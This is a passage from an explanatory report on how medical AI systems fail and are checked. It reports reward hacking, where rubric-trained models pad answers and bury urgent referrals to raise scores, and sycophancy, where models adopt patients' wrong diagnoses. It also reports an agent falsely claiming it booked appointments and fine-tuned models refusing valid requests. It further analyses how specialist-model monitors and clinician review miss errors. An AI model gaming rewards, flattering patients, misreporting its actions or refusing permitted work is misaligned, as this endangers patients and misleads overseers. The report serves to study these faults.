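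*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger loss on criteria that physicians wrote. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6% to 32.1%. On HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, its score fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, the model wrote 2,165 characters before it first advised calling 911.

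Cutting the answers by 42% left the physician-criteria score about the same, so length was not the whole problem. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the training reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore score much higher after losing its key advice and gaining an irrelevant name. Lyu and colleagues' reported gains on HealthBench are also ordinary rubric scores, so they do not rule out a similar loss.

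All of this evidence comes from fairly small models and AI judges, and none of it measures patient outcomes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version once, and used the larger models only with the weak grader. Their panel is also an imperfect reference, and may sometimes have been wrong when it rejected credit that the strong grader gave. In a separate comparison with medical experts' verdicts, the three panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 on macro F1, and the strong grader scored 80.2.

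Another team reproduced the reversal with a different training grader, but with the same base model and questions. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ordinary rubric training, the model won only 10.6% of comparisons with its original version on medical test questions and 22.1% on HealthBench.

### Agreeing with the patient

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's belief at the expense of accuracy. It can arise without any rubric, because people who rank answers may favour those that agree with the user. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes it as a possible result of taking helpfulness too far, since an answer seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right. If Mary says her swollen leg is surely from the heat, a nurse ranking the answers should mark down those that agree. But the nurse may miss the false premise, or give an answer credit for accepting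 it warmly.

A model can answer a factual question correctly and still comply with a request that contradicts the answer. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for misleading information about 50 drugs, such as why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. The models had matched the drugs' generic and brand names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused for the right reason in 94% of cases.

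Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate for similar requests about cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and the fine-tuned Llama3-8B with 12. They report that fine-tuning did not lead to over-rejection, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a medical product. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate well, and these models are now old.

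Newer models still accept wrong diagnoses when a patient insists on them, though the best of these models do so less often. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases, asking for the five most likely diagnoses in each. A simulated patient then insisted on a different diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted a wrong diagnosis from the patient in 23.2% of conversations. The figure was 32.1% when the patient's diagnosis was close to the right one, and 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed.

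The researchers also had patients insist they had diseases that do not exist. Gemma-3-27B adopted the invented diagnosis in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. When patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7%. Medical fine-tuning seemed to help. MedGemma-27B, which shares a base model with Gemma-3-27B, adopted the invented diagnosis in 26.2% of conversations.

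When a patient expressed doubt without naming another diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Changing a diagnosis is reasonable if the first one was wrong, but accuracy on the exam-style cases also fell. When the patient insisted on a close but wrong diagnosis, the models' accuracy fell by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points. The rates may differ in ordinary use because the cases used more medical language than most patients would, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes.

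Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found lower rates with settled medical facts and a single challenge. They ran 1.2 million trials with five open models, 500 questions and false claims that a physician had checked. The models sided with the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it was in the first message, and in 7.0% when the user made it after a correct answer. The second rate was 9.0% for users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% for laypeople. Decision-support software may therefore be most likely to agree with a wrong dose when the doctor sounds sure of it.

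Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions only reduced the rate after a challenge from 7.8% to 6.3%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate after a challenge and also judged all the trials, which calls for some caution, although its verdicts agreed closely with human ones in a sample of 480. HealthBench would miss much of this behaviour because no patient objects to the model's reply.

Training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on ordinary replies that had been rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four tests, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief. Two models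 trained on colder versions of the same replies lost little or no accuracy, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the extra errors. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a warm model entertaining the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack.

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so a company could cause the problem by training a model on nurses' warm example answers, before anyone ranks anything. None of these medical experiments compares a model before and after training on clinicians' rankings. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same rankings, give one copy extra pairs in which the better answer politely contradicts the patient, and then compare how both respond to patients who state false beliefs.

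### False reassurance and needless referral

A frightened patient may want to hear that a symptom is harmless, and a calm answer reads well to a rater who sees only the transcript, whether or not it is right. Manoranjan and colleagues simulated several types of patient, including a "diagnosis avoider" who feared the model's diagnosis and pushed for one that seemed easier to accept. The models adopted the avoider's belief less often than that of the patient who claimed a rare disease. Average rates for the avoider and two other types of patient ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%. These results are only indirect evidence of false reassurance, because the researchers did not choose the diagnoses the avoider pushed for on the basis that they were milder.

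Reassurance can also do harm when the fear is unfounded. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* discusses a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A model tuned on human ratings may list unlikely ways of catching HIV and then reassure the patient, which accommodates the fear that treatment tries to disprove. The paper's argument is clinical and not based on measurements, but it describes a case where raters could mistake a harmful answer for a kind one.

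Raters may reward needless referral because it looks cautious and its downsides don't appear in the conversation. Suppose 10,000 people call and 100 of them have an emergency. One model sends 90 of the emergencies and 10% of the other callers to hospital. A more cautious model sends 97 of the emergencies and 40% of the others. It catches seven more emergencies but makes 2,970 more needless referrals, or about 424 for each additional emergency. A nurse who reads the answers one at a time may prefer the cautious answer each time without seeing that total.

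Rubrics can also teach superficial caution. In the Scale AI study, the model went from meeting 25.6% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60.4%, the largest rise of any category, but the judges without the rubric rated its safety slightly lower than before. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that recommending an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower the ordinary rubric reward, because no criterion forbade it.

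Over-referral is common in tests of triage, though its cause is less clear. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested models on notes from telephone triage in *ALLMTS* and found over-triage rates of up to 44% when the models decided directly. Their own system, which makes a model work through telephone nurses' guidelines, reduced over-triage to 2% or less on a subset of the cases. The researchers work for the company that built the system, so the result needs an outside test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. It suggested safety-oriented training as a possible cause but did not test this.

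A model can also make both mistakes often. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. More caution would lower only the first figure, so to lower both, the model has to get better at telling the cases apart. Test format may account for some of these errors. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) includes cases in which a model chose the wrong multiple-choice letter but gave free-text advice that AI judges considered correct.

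### Defences and their gaps

A stronger grader is the most direct defence against undeserved credit. It helped considerably in the Scale AI study, though some undeserved credit remained, and it costs much more to run. It can't fix a rubric that leaves out what matters, and it may even follow such a rubric more closely.

Developers can change the scoring so that padding no longer raises the score. Ryu and colleagues combine the usual rubric score, R, with a precision score, P, which is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. When the two are weighted equally, the reward is 2PR/(P + R). An answer with a rubric score of 0.80 and a precision of 0.30 gets 0.44, while one with 0.70 for both gets 0.70. Training on this reward raised the model's win rate against its original version from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical test questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench,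 again according to an AI judge. But the method counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a rubric criterion. If Mary's rubric doesn't include the question about which leg is swollen, asking it lowers the precision score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead divides a rubric into two to five groups of related criteria. A group earns points only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0% to 36.8%, still far below the untrained model's 54.1%. Points from one group can also still make up for a failure in another. The researchers also tried a stronger drift penalty with the ordinary rubric reward, but the score recovered only when the model had stopped learning.

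Early stopping means ending training before the model gets worse. The training grader's score can't show when to stop, because it may still be rising at that point. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, and developers end training when the gap stops shrinking. In all four main runs, this point was within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

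This signal measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the signal kept improving almost to the end, although the judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the final one. Early stopping therefore limits the damage from a weak grader but offers little protection against an incomplete rubric.

Adding rubric criteria during training can catch faults that nobody foresaw. Ryu and colleagues describe OnlineRubrics, a method that compares the current model's answers with those of a reference model at every training step and adds criteria for the differences. If the current model starts burying emergency advice, a new criterion can penalise it. But if both models' answers omit the question of which of Mary's legs is swollen, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion for it. A language model has to write these criteria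 because physicians could not do so at every step. Physicians could review the model's worst habits every few hundred steps, but training might reward a new one in the meantime.

The most informative check would use clinicians who took no part in writing the rubrics or rating the training answers. They would compare the trained model's answers with the original model's in random order, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. To test for sycophancy, they would also need conversations in which the patient objects to correct advice. Neither the Scale AI study nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran such a check, because both used AI judges for the final comparison.

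Clinicians' judgments would have weaknesses too. Lyu and colleagues found that clinicians often disagree about which answer is better. Clinicians may also favour answers that are long and look complete, as those in the study by Elhassan and colleagues seemed to. A panel that compares 300 pairs of answers could easily detect a preference as strong as 78% to 22%. But if one in 1,000 of the trained model's answers is dangerous, there is only a 26% chance that its 300 answers in the comparison include even one.

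A held-out panel also loses its independence if the company keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are all exactly as good as the original, and clinicians compare each with it on 300 questions. On average, the luckiest version will win about 55% of its comparisons, and the company might release it as an improvement. To check whether it is actually better, the company would need new questions and, preferably, new clinicians.

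## Checking models and handing patients over to people

Because training on clinicians' feedback doesn't rule out dangerous answers, companies add safeguards that work during care. These include other models that check the one talking to the patient, and people who take over a call or approve what the software has written.

### Why Hippocratic AI uses many models

To hold a twenty-minute conversation, a model needs a long prompt containing everything said so far, its instructions and the remaining tasks. Very little of this is relevant to whether a dose is too high. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in the 2024 Polaris paper that language models reason better with targeted instructions, which is why the specialist models handle the medical checks. They add in the April 2026 paper that a single model is a single point of failure. As a call gets longer, the model becomes more likely to forget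 something, and nothing else would catch the mistake.

Speed is another reason to use several models. The 2026 paper sets a target of less than about a second between the patient's last word and the agent's first, with roughly half of that for the language model. Several medium-sized models can work in parallel within this limit. When guidance changes, the company can also retrain the medication specialist model without retraining the others.

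These are good reasons for separate checks, but a check doesn't have to be a language model. In the 2024 design, the primary model doesn't receive the patient's medical record or date of birth until a separate component has compared the caller's details with a database. Until then, a caller can't trick the model into revealing a diagnosis from the record, because the record isn't in its prompt.

### One turn of a call

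Suppose a patient with stage 3b chronic kidney disease, a moderate to severe loss of kidney function, wants to take ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen could damage his kidneys further. The speech recogniser turns his words into text, and a program sends each specialist model a prompt built from the conversation so far and the current state of the call.

The medication specialist has two models. The first, a detector, lists the drugs the patient has mentioned. The system then looks up ibuprofen in a table that physicians have approved for his condition. If he has said how much he takes, the second model compares the dose with his prescription or the permitted maximum and classes it as correct, high or low.

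The specialists answer in fixed fields that ordinary code can read. The code updates the state of the call and turns the answers into tasks for the primary model. Here the task is to tell the patient to avoid ibuprofen because of his kidney disease. The code inserts the task into the primary model's prompt, and the primary model writes the reply the patient hears.

In another of the paper's examples, a patient takes 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day, or 4,800 mg. The medication specialist warns that more than 3,200 mg could be harmful and calls in the human intervention specialist, and the agent asks the patient to hold for a nurse. That is the right outcome, but the limit is high. It is the usual prescription maximum, while American over-the-counter packs allow 1,200 mg a day. A rule set at 3,200 mg would not flag someone who takes 400 mg six times a day, which is twice the over-the-counter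 limit.

In this procedure, the specialists finish before the primary model writes its reply, and no other model reads the reply before the patient hears it. If the primary model doesn't carry out the task, the specialists can detect this only on the next turn. Some specialists run asynchronously, so the primary model doesn't wait for them. Their warnings may come a turn or more late, and the patient may have hung up by then.

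The checklist specialist tracks which tasks the primary model has completed, but the two models' outputs may differ on whether a topic such as diet is finished. To keep calls from getting stuck, the company gives the primary model control over when to move on, and the specialist only records the change. Conversations flow better, but the specialist can't stop the primary model from leaving a section before covering chest pain.

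More specialists also mean more false alarms, which Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge can add noise for the primary model. Suppose each of 30 specialists raises a false alarm in 1% of turns, independently of the others. At least one would raise a false alarm in 26% of turns (1 − 0.99³⁰), and a call with 40 turns would contain about 12 needless tasks. The company can make the specialists less sensitive, but then they will miss more real problems.

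### How much the checks reduce errors

The 2026 paper compares the fourth version of Polaris with its own primary model working alone and with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Error rate | GPT-4o | Primary model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Labs and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Medical speech recognition | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
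| Clarifying misunderstandings | 24.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |

If the first three rows are right, the specialists prevent all but one in 310 of the primary model's medication errors, one in 150 of its errors with labs and vital signs, and about one in 106 of its escalation errors. The company measured these rates by auditing live calls, but the table doesn't give the number of calls or decisions audited. That number matters when rates are this low, because if auditors found one error in 10,000 decisions, the true rate could still be almost 0.06%.

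The comparison with the primary model alone probably exaggerates how much the specialist models add. The company trained them all together, so the primary model learned to rely on the specialists for their tasks. A model trained to work alone might make fewer errors than this one does with the specialists switched off.

GPT-4o is a weak baseline. OpenAI released it in May 2024, almost two years before the paper came out, by which time much stronger models were available. Mukherjee and colleagues chose it because many voice services used it, so the comparison is relevant to anyone considering buying one of those services. But the comparison can't show whether a current model would need thirty helpers.

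The company's 2024 tests suggest that part of the benefit came from better reference information. When patients misstated a prescribed dose, GPT-4 responded correctly in 97% of cases and Polaris in 94%. When patients mentioned an over-the-counter drug that was unsuitable for their condition, GPT-4 responded correctly in 56% of cases and Polaris, which could look up such drugs in the physicians' table, in 89%. A fairer comparison would give a current model the same tables and patient records and test it on the same calls.

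The agent in the 2026 paper sometimes tells a patient that it has booked an appointment when it hasn't. Adding a verifier that checks the scheduling system during the call cut the rate of this error from 0.49% to 0.13%, a reduction of about three quarters. The clinical specialists supposedly do better, preventing more than 99% of errors, even though judging whether a symptom is serious is much harder than looking up a booking. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the booking errors that remained before the verifier was added may have been unusually hard to catch. Still, the contrast is a reason to want outside confirmation of the clinical figures.

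### Errors that several checks share

Adding specialist models doesn't reduce the 7.3% speech-recognition error, because they all read the same transcript. Suppose the patient with kidney disease says he takes Celebrex, an anti-inflammatory drug that can harm his kidneys, and the recogniser writes "Celexa", an antidepressant already on his chart. The medication specialist looks up Celexa and finds no problem, and the primary model has no basis for flagging an error either.

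If two checks each miss 5% of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If 2% of errors come from a misheard drug name that both checks miss, the joint miss rate can't fall below 2%. If each check still misses 5% overall and the remaining misses are independent, the joint rate is 2.09%, more than eight times 0.25%. Adding a third check that misses the same 2% lowers the rate only to about 2.003%.

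The company's own audits traced most form-filling errors to causes outside the model. Polaris fills in forms from what patients say, extracting answers during the call and again from the full transcript, then reconciling the two versions. In late 2025, reviewers rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of live calls and found at least one error in 0.58% of the calls in one period and 0.44% in another. In 60% of the calls with an error, they traced it to speech recognition or to orchestration, the software that connects the parts, including cases where nobody had set up the form. Even a perfect form-filling model would therefore have left errors in about three calls in 1,000.

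A check is more useful if it draws on something other than the transcript. The booking verifier does this by consulting the scheduling system. For names, dates and medicines on a form, Polaris reads the value back to the patient and saves it only if he confirms it. He can then say that he takes Celebrex, but the correction works only if he is paying attention and the recogniser transcribes him correctly the second time. Plausibility checks are weaker. The 2024 system would flag a systolic blood pressure of 500, but if a patient said 150 and the recogniser wrote 115, the number would look normal.

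An audit can have the same problem, because a reviewer who reads only the transcript will mark the advice about Celexa as correct. In the 2026 paper, the new recogniser got medicines and numbers wrong in 0.5% of cases (50 in 10,000) on real calls, while the full system's medication error rate was one in 10,000. The two rates may count different things, and many misheard words are harmless or get corrected later in the call. A hospital should still ask whether the auditors listened to the recordings.

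### When to call a nurse

Polaris uses three models to decide whether a patient should be transferred to a human. A symptom detector checks every turn of the conversation and must distinguish real symptoms from figures of speech, such as a patient calling their job "a pain in the neck". If it finds a possible symptom, the primary model asks a set of follow-up questions, and a state model decides when the answers are complete. An evaluator then decides whether to transfer the call.

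These steps must all succeed, whereas with two checks on the same answer, only one has to catch the error. If Mary, the invented patient with heart failure, mentions that her shoes are tight, the detector must flag a symptom, the state model must wait for the important answers, the evaluator must trigger a transfer, and a nurse must pick up. If each of the three models is right 98% of the time and a nurse picks up 95% of the time, about 89% of such patients reach a nurse (0.98³ × 0.95).

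The evaluator's output is yes or no, but its training examples in effect set a threshold for how worrying a call must be to get a yes. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but also causes more needless transfers.

Raising the threshold can still help more patients if staff are overloaded. Suppose a service makes 10,000 calls a day and transfers 122 of them to nurses, including 12 emergencies. If the nurses can take only 60 calls and can't tell which are urgent, they will reach about 6 of the 12. With a higher threshold, the service transfers 26 calls, including 10 emergencies, and the nurses reach all 10. If there were enough nurses for all 122 calls, the lower threshold would be safer.

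Mukherjee and colleagues report that Hippocratic AI's immediate transfers fell from 1.22% of connected calls in June 2025 to 0.26% in August. Total escalations, which also include calls that staff review within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% to 0.77%, or by 2,630 per 100,000 connected calls. The paper also uses these figures to compare Polaris 3 with Polaris 4, so new models probably account for much of the change, though a different mix of calls could have contributed.

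The company credits better follow-up questions and reports that the escalation specialist's error rate fell at the same time, from 0.32% to 0.07%. This is encouraging, but missed emergencies can increase even when the overall error rate falls. Suppose 310 of the 320 errors in 100,000 calls were needless escalations and ten were missed emergencies. If the new version makes 40 needless escalations and misses 30 emergencies in as many calls, total errors fall to 70 while missed emergencies triple. A hospital therefore needs a separate rate for each type of error.

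If the 0.07% error rate is a share of all connected calls, most of those calls probably contained nothing to escalate, and there was about one escalation error for every 11 escalations. Reviewers classed all the errors as "no harm", but no one can tell from a recording what happened to the patient afterwards.

The best evidence on whether the fall was safe would come from the calls on which the two versions disagree. The company could run both on the same recordings and have outside clinicians listen to the calls that only Polaris 3 would have escalated. If they heard 300 of these and found no missed emergency, the true rate could still be about 1%. With 2,630 such calls in every 100,000, that would mean about 26 missed emergencies per 100,000 calls. The company would also need to find out how many patients who mentioned a symptom but were not handed over to a person went to an emergency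 department, were admitted to hospital or died within a week or so. It would then need to compare those results with the earlier version's on similar calls.

### Clinicians who approve the output

A hospital can go further and require a clinician to approve everything the software produces. This can work for written output such as a call summary, a draft message or a consultation note, but not for a live phone call, in which the patient hears each reply within about a second. The value of this review depends on how often the clinician notices a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers that rate.

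Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors first answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

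In 48 decisions, however, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more kindly, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But a company that adds citations to help clinicians check answers should also test whether the citations make wrong answers more persuasive.

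In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a wrong judgement in 29 cases and abandoning a right one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed a higher share of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

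Training doctors about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The group shown suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers scored significantly lower than the group shown error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

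Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. It also reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than AI alone. They should have done better if they had caught many of the AI's mistakes and rarely overruled it when it was right.

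All these experiments tested advice to clinicians who were making a decision themselves. Approving drafts is a different task, and clinicians could catch a smaller share of errors because they may never form their own opinion. But they could catch a larger share of plain factual errors, such as a wrong date.

Approval also catches fewer errors as the model improves. Suppose a nurse approves 200 drafts a day, spending a minute on each, and 1% are wrong. If she catches 65% of the errors, as the doctors did in the study by Chanda and colleagues, she stops 1.3 errors a day and lets 0.7 through. Now suppose only 0.1% are wrong, and her catch rate drops to 20% because she hardly ever sees a mistake. She lets 0.16 errors through a day, so patients are safer. But she stops only one error every 25 working days, after about 83 hours of reading.

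A hospital can measure the catch rate by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and withdrawing any that the nurse approves. It can also ask her to write down her own view of a sample of calls before she sees the software's summary. She needs to work from the recording, because if the transcript wrongly says "Celexa", she will read the same error and approve a summary with the wrong drug.

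## How companies test for harm before and after release

Specialist models and nurses on standby reduce the number of harmful answers, but someone still has to test the finished system to find out how many remain. Hippocratic AI has thousands of clinicians phone its agents, while OpenAI mostly has physicians read written answers. Harmful answers are harder to count after release, because both companies have to find a few harmful conversations among millions of ordinary ones.

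### From a test call to a harm grade

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a preprint from Hippocratic AI, describes the four stages of the company's RWE-LLM test programme: preparation, a tiered review of test calls, correction of faults, and continuous monitoring. The participating clinicians had an average of 11.5 years of experience.

Suppose a nurse plays Mary, the invented heart-failure patient, and phones the agent to say that her left leg has been swollen since yesterday. The agent advises her to eat less salt. The nurse flags the call because swelling in one leg can be a sign of a blood clot. A specially trained team of the company's nurses then decides whether her concern is valid and how serious the mistake is. An emergency or primary care physician makes the final decision in difficult cases.

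Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* lists five grades: correct, wrong but harmless, minor harm, severe harm and fatal. The grades describe potential harm. The nurse playing Mary has no clot, so the reviewers have to judge what the advice about salt could have done to a patient who had one.

The procedure depends heavily on the nurse who makes the call, who has to play the patient and judge the agent at the same time. If she misses a mistake, the call apparently counts as correct. The company's nurses and physicians can dismiss or regrade her concerns, but the published procedure doesn't include checking the calls that nobody flagged. The measured harm rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

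It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to responses or calls. *Built For Trust* describes clinicians scoring every response, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues' April 2026 paper refers to the share of calls. If 99.9% of responses are correct and a call contains 40 responses, about 3.9% of calls contain at least one error (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), assuming errors are independent. If 99.9% of calls are error-free, 0.1% contain at least one error.

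### Results by version

In August 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) cited 7,700 clinicians and 775,000 test calls, and reported 99.89% correct advice and no severe harm for "the latest versions". The table compares these figures with the earlier results.

| Version | Correct | Wrong, no harm | Minor harm | Severe harm | Death | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Polaris | about 80% | – | – | – | – | RWE-LLM preprint |
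| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | – | 1.32% | 0.06% | – | RWE-LLM preprint |
| Polaris 1.0, later figures | 93.23% | 4.55% | 1.83% | 0.32% | 0.06% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 1.02% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.00% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| "Final version" of the study | 99.58% | – | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
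| Polaris 4.0 | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| "Latest versions", August 2026 | 99.89% | – | – | 0.00% | – | Hippocratic AI |
| Human clinicians | 81.16% | 14.72% | 4.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Mukherjee and colleagues |

The reports differ on the size of the study. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Hippocratic AI's chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), counted 307,038 test calls by 6,234 clinicians (5,969 nurses and 265 physicians). Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted 306,965 calls by 6,527 clinicians (6,294 nurses and 233 physicians). The later count has 73 fewer calls and 32 fewer physicians, so further testing would not explain the difference. The 2026 paper cites the same preprint for its numbers, so the company probably cleaned the data or reclassified some clinicians in a revision. The difference hardly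 affects the safety results.

The disagreement about accuracy matters more. The preprint tested four systems, the last of which was Polaris 3.0, so the "final version" with 99.58% correct (a 0.42% error rate) should be Polaris 3.0. But the 2026 paper also gives 99.38% for Polaris 3.0 (a 0.62% error rate). The 95% confidence interval for the higher accuracy is 99.53% to 99.63%, which excludes 99.38%, so the two figures must come from different calls or different grading. Grading 120 of 60,000 calls differently would produce the gap.

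The figures for Polaris 1.0 changed even more. The 2025 report lists its rate of severe harm as 0.06%, and the 2026 report lists it as 0.32%. Severe harm therefore rose from 0.06% to 0.10% with the move to Polaris 2.0 on the older figures, but fell by more than two thirds on the newer ones. Both reports present the versions as steady progress, but whether the second version was safer than the first depends on which figure is right.

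Part of the rise from 99.38% to 99.90% could be because Polaris 4.0 had an easier test. Mukherjee and colleagues report its results for "all connected calls", which suggests live calls with patients, whereas the results for earlier versions come from clinicians' test calls. Clinicians on test calls try to find errors, while many patients only want to confirm an appointment.

The choice of cases can greatly change the measured error rate. On Hippocratic AI's product page for Polaris 5.0, the older Polaris 4.0 scores 87.19% on a drug safety benchmark and 95.56% on a clinical escalation benchmark. In the audits of live calls, Polaris 4.0's error rates were 0.01% for medications and 0.07% for escalation. Its drug error rate was therefore almost 1,300 times as high on the benchmark as in the live calls. Probably every benchmark item contains a difficulty, such as two drugs with similar names,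 while most live calls give the agent few chances to make that kind of mistake. Both figures can be true, but a hospital whose patients take ten medicines each should give more weight to the benchmark.

An average can also hide lower accuracy for some groups of patients. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* gives an accuracy of 99.83% in Spanish and 99.09% across nine non-English languages, including Spanish. If the nine languages are weighted equally, the other eight average about 99.0%, with an error rate roughly six times that of Spanish.

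The newest headline figure is also hard to tie to a specific version. Hippocratic AI gave a figure of 99.90% correct guidance for the Polaris architecture in general. Two weeks later, in its release on Polaris 5.0, it attributed 99.89% to "earlier generations" and reported benchmark scores for the new version. In the August release, it then attributed 99.89% to the latest versions. The 0.01-point difference is trivial, but a buyer needs to know which software produced the result and on how many calls. Polaris 6 Ultra came out in November, so none of these figures can cover it.

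### The comparison with nurses

The August release also claims that Polaris exceeds "the human clinician benchmark". That benchmark seems to be the 81.16% in the table, which would mean that clinicians give wrong advice almost one time in five.

The clinicians were probably nurses. Mukherjee's *Polaris 2.0* describes a test in which American physicians and nurses judged the full system against American nurses. The 2026 paper names the same kinds of judges and refers only to "equivalent tasks". Neither text describes those tasks, gives the number of nurses, or reports whether the judges knew which answers came from the software.

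The most important detail is what the nurses were allowed to look up. Polaris has access to the patient's prescription and a table of unsuitable drugs. A nurse at work would also check the chart before telling a patient with kidney disease what to take for a headache. If the nurses couldn't do that in the test, it measured their memory, and the 81.16% figure would be weak evidence about the advice nurses give on the phone.

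Most of the nurses' errors were harmless as well. Harmless errors made up 14.72 of the 18.84 percentage points, and errors causing minor harm made up the other 4.12. Polaris 4.0 had lower rates of both, and neither it nor the nurses made errors that caused severe harm.

The share of correct advice is a poor basis for this comparison, as the older versions show. Per 100,000 calls, the nurses' rate works out to 4,120 minor harms, and Polaris 2.0's rates to 130 minor and 100 severe ones. If a severe harm counts as much as 50 minor ones, Polaris 2.0 scores 5,130 and the nurses 4,120, so the software does worse despite being right 98.75% of the time. It does better only if a severe harm counts as less than about 40 minor ones.

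The absence of severely harmful advice in the nurses' sample may be due to chance. The smallest sample that yields exactly 81.16%, 14.72% and 4.12% is 897, although the actual sample could be much larger. If nurses gave severely harmful advice as often as Polaris 2.0 did, a sample of 897 would still have a 41% chance of containing no cases.

### What zero severe harms shows

The same caution applies to the zeros for Polaris. If the true rate of severe harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With no events in n calls, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. A higher true rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

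The next step is to find n. The study's 307,000 calls were spread over four systems, and only those made to the final version count towards its zero. The published intervals give a good idea of how many there were. For a share p in n calls, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. The final version's interval extends 0.05 percentage points from 99.58%, so

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.9958 × 0.0042 / 0.0005² ≈ 64,000.

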